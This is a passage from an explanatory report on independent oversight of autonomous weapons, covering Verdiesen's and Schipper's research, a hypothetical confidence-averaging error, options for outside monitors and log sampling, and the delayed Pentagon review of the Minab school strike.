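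In the *observation stage*, each requirement gets at least one test. Some tests have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the drone left its area, and others need statistics. Software can run some of the tests and people can do the rest. If a thorough check would delay operations, people can do it at random intervals. The tests either confirm that the drone and its operators met the requirements or produce evidence of a violation, which should lead to an inquiry. If the tests repeatedly find violations of the same requirement, either the drone or the requirement needs to change.

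Verdiesen's thesis adds a review stage, in which a forum such as a court, a parliament or an audit committee questions the people responsible. The findings then go into the next round of interpretation. Verdiesen suggests that the committees that review new weapons under Article 36 could make sure this happens.

The researchers tried the method on an unarmed drone because some of them were not comfortable working on a weapon. The drone had to stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an electronic warfare threat. Before the flight, staff check that the weather is suitable and that they have a map and the boundaries of all three areas. They then calculate a route and ask for approval. After the drone lands, they compare its recorded route with the boundaries and note any violation in the debriefing report.

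The researchers simulated these procedures with coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from step to step as the process meets each condition. The simulation shows that people can write down such a procedure and follow its steps in order, but not how many violations it would catch, because the test involved no drone flights.

It also leaves open the gap that Verdiesen wanted to close, the lack of independent monitoring while a weapon is in use. The researchers assumed that nobody could contact the drone in flight, so all their checks take place before take-off or after landing. They note that the norms could cover behaviour in flight if contact were possible, and Verdiesen leaves that to future work.

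### An average of 99 per cent

The thesis also describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon with air-to-ground missiles protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. It detects three people behind a rock 300 metres away, aiming weapons at the soldiers. Its facial recognition software identifies them as members of an enemy group with 99% confidence, which meets the requirement, and the weapon attacks.

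The after-action review finds that the software's confidence was 100% for two of the people and only 97% for the third. An outside audit committee discovers why the weapon attacked anyway. It had applied the requirement to the average:

(97 + 100 + 100)/3 = 99.

Engineers correct the requirement, and an Article 36 committee reviews the modified weapon before anyone uses it again.

The average becomes more misleading as the group grows. If the software is 100% confident about everyone else, the average is still 99% when it is only 90% confident about one person in a group of ten, or 50% confident about one person in a group of fifty. An automatic monitor using the same average would have reported no violation. The reviewers found the error because the records contained the individual scores and the reviewers compared those scores with the rule's purpose. An outside body should therefore write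 its own tests from the norm instead of copying the engineers' version of the requirement.

Even the corrected rule would not establish that the three people were enemies, because software can give a wrong identification a high confidence score. An auditor should be suspicious of a score of 100%. However, people who are aiming weapons at soldiers may be lawful targets whoever they are. Whether the attack met the requirement would therefore not settle whether it was lawful.

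### What the method cannot observe

Meeting every requirement does not guarantee that civilians are protected. Suppose the commander counts no vehicles and renews the authority at 08:30, and a munition hits the refugees' tractors at 08:51. Both the commander and the munition have met every requirement in the table above. The only evidence of the failure may come from outside the system, such as a call from the clinic, so civilians and aid organisations also need a way to contact the outside body. The review could then add a requirement that the authority lapses as soon as anyone reports people fleeing.

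Schipper concludes that the method is of limited use for distinction, proportionality and necessity, because these rules depend on knowledge and judgement. A test can confirm that the commander entered a figure for acceptable civilian deaths, but not that the figure was reasonable. To judge that, a lawyer would have to examine what the commander knew at the time.

The method also cannot show why the software chose the tractor. Schipper therefore argues for making the software's inner workings open to inspection, along with more testing and better control of data. A prosecutor does not need this access to find out whether the commander counted the vehicles, but an engineer needs it to correct the fault.

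### What experts and soldiers said

The research on this framework is based on small samples. Verdiesen interviewed a professor, an aerospace researcher and two air force drone operators for background. Of the 33 experts Verdiesen invited to online panels on the road-clearing weapon, 14 took part and 12 gave usable answers.

The panels ranked six options before and after a discussion of values. Both times they ranked a weapon that only warned the soldiers first, followed by two versions that needed human approval to attack, then two that attacked automatically. Rejecting all the options came last. After the discussion, the automatic version with facial recognition moved ahead of the other automatic one. Verdiesen takes this as a sign that discussing values changes people's views, but with twelve people and no comparison group, the change could easily be chance.

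The panels' disagreement about the 99% figure is more useful for designing oversight. Military participants thought it made the weapon more reliable, whereas an expert in computer vision thought it was too uncertain. If the interpretation stage includes no such expert, the group may write 99% into the requirements and consider the matter settled.

Schipper's study, carried out in April and May 2025, drew on three policy documents and eleven interviews. The interviewees were two policymakers, two legal advisers, four commanders, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. Schipper found the framework good at locating gaps in oversight but not at closing them. Autonomous weapons strain legal reviews before use, the targeting process and accountability afterwards. Schipper chose the interviewees for their expertise, so the study cannot show how common their opinions are in the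 Dutch army.

Several interviewees worried that existing procedures assume there is a person to question and punish. One observed that nobody can exact retribution on a machine. This is a serious problem when a munition makes a mistake nobody could have prevented. It is less serious when supervision fails, because a person leaves a post unstaffed or renews an authority without checking, and investigators can identify that person from a good log.

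### Who could monitor a mission under way

An outsider has little chance of stopping a weapon during a 40-second dive. But an absent supervisor, a broken link or a run of careless renewals can go on for many minutes, which gives an outsider time to raise the alarm. A live monitor should therefore watch the supervisors more than the targets.

| Monitor | Able to act within six hours? | Independence from the commander | Main weakness |
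|---|---|---|---|
| Legal adviser with a direct line to higher authority | Yes | Limited | May have helped to plan the mission |
| Inspectorate | Yes, with live access | Greater, if it reports outside the chain of command | Needs trained staff and secure links |
| Parliamentary body | Rarely | High | Members may leak or take sides |
| International body | Hardly ever | Highest | Usually needs the state's consent |

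A legal adviser is the easiest outside check to arrange. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, and American law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice. But in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said that military lawyers should not be roadblocks. An adviser worried about their career may now hesitate to call a general about a careless renewal.

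The Dutch military police officer is a good starting point for an inspectorate, because that officer is already with the mission and reports through a separate channel. A read-only screen could show the inspector which seats are occupied, which links work and when the commander last renewed the authority. Software could flag anything missing, so one inspector might cover several battalions.

Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces has wide access but no power of command. The commissioner can visit any unit unannounced and demand information from the defence minister. The minister may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy, and must defend the refusal before parliament's defence committee. The commissioner deals mainly with soldiers' rights, so monitoring weapons would require new expertise. Parliament would also be better at checking the inspectorate's work each month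 than at watching a mission.

International bodies are even slower. Additional Protocol I provides for a fact-finding commission, which was set up in 1991 and can investigate only with the consent of the parties concerned. It began its first investigation in 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine. Such a body could be valuable after a disputed strike, when few people would believe an inquiry by either side.

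### Secrecy, speed and divided command

Armed forces have good reason to keep outsiders away from live operations. The munitions' video reveals where the battalion is looking and what it knows, and a leak could get soldiers killed. To reduce this danger, the inspector might see only the data on seats, links and renewals during the mission, while the target video stays sealed for 30 days. If there is a credible report of civilian deaths, an inspector with security clearance should see the video at once, because a fault could cause more deaths before the 30 days are up.

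Outside monitoring need not slow the mission down, since the battalion does not have to wait for the inspector's approval. Reviewing the mission afterwards is a bigger problem, because each one produces up to 72 hours of video and no inspectorate could watch it all. It can read a random sample of logs instead. Suppose the operators left a seat empty on 10 of 200 missions. An inspector who reads 20 logs has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who reads 60 has a 97% chance.

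Sampling is much better at finding bad habits than single lapses. If the seat was empty on only one of the 200 missions, reading 20 logs gives a 10% chance of finding it. The inspectorate should therefore also read the log of every mission after which somebody reports civilian harm. It has to choose the random sample itself, after the missions, so that no battalion knows beforehand which of its logs the inspectorate will read.

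An inspector who can report but not command avoids the most difficult objection, which is that a battalion cannot take orders from two people during a battle. If a seat is empty at 08:35, the inspector tells the employing commander. If it is still empty at 08:40, the inspector calls the brigade commander, who can order the battalion to pause the munitions.

An inspector should not have a stop button, even though operators can safely share permission to stop an attack. The button would give the inspector the authority and the practical possibility to suspend an attack, which brings a duty to do so even on the narrow British interpretation of Article 57. The inspector would then become another supervisor and might later have to judge their own conduct.

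The disadvantage is that the brigade commander may ignore the call, in which case the munitions keep operating. But the log contains the time of the warning, so neither commander can later claim not to have known.

### The review of the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using AI-assisted targeting software, but people approved the targets, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault. The case is relevant here because of how long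 the review has taken.

The Pentagon's investigation into a deadly strike on a school in Iran began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same article reports that the military delayed a separate review of the intelligence. By 19 June the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). There was still no full public account on 1 July, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

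In September 2026, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, and its account does not replace an official release. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. It does not appear to have published them since.

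Some of the delay may be justified, because investigators have to interview witnesses and protect intelligence sources, and the war made both harder. But these reasons explain a slow investigation better than they explain five months of silence after the investigation had reached its final stages. Meanwhile, outsiders have no official findings to help them check whether the military has corrected whatever led it to attack a school.

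The Pentagon controls the investigation and its publication. An outside body would need the right to publish without the Pentagon's consent, after removing details that could endanger people. It could have 30 days to release the basic facts and six months for a full report, and would have to explain any extension to Congress. It would also need its own copy of the records from the first day, or the Pentagon could make it miss every deadline by withholding them.
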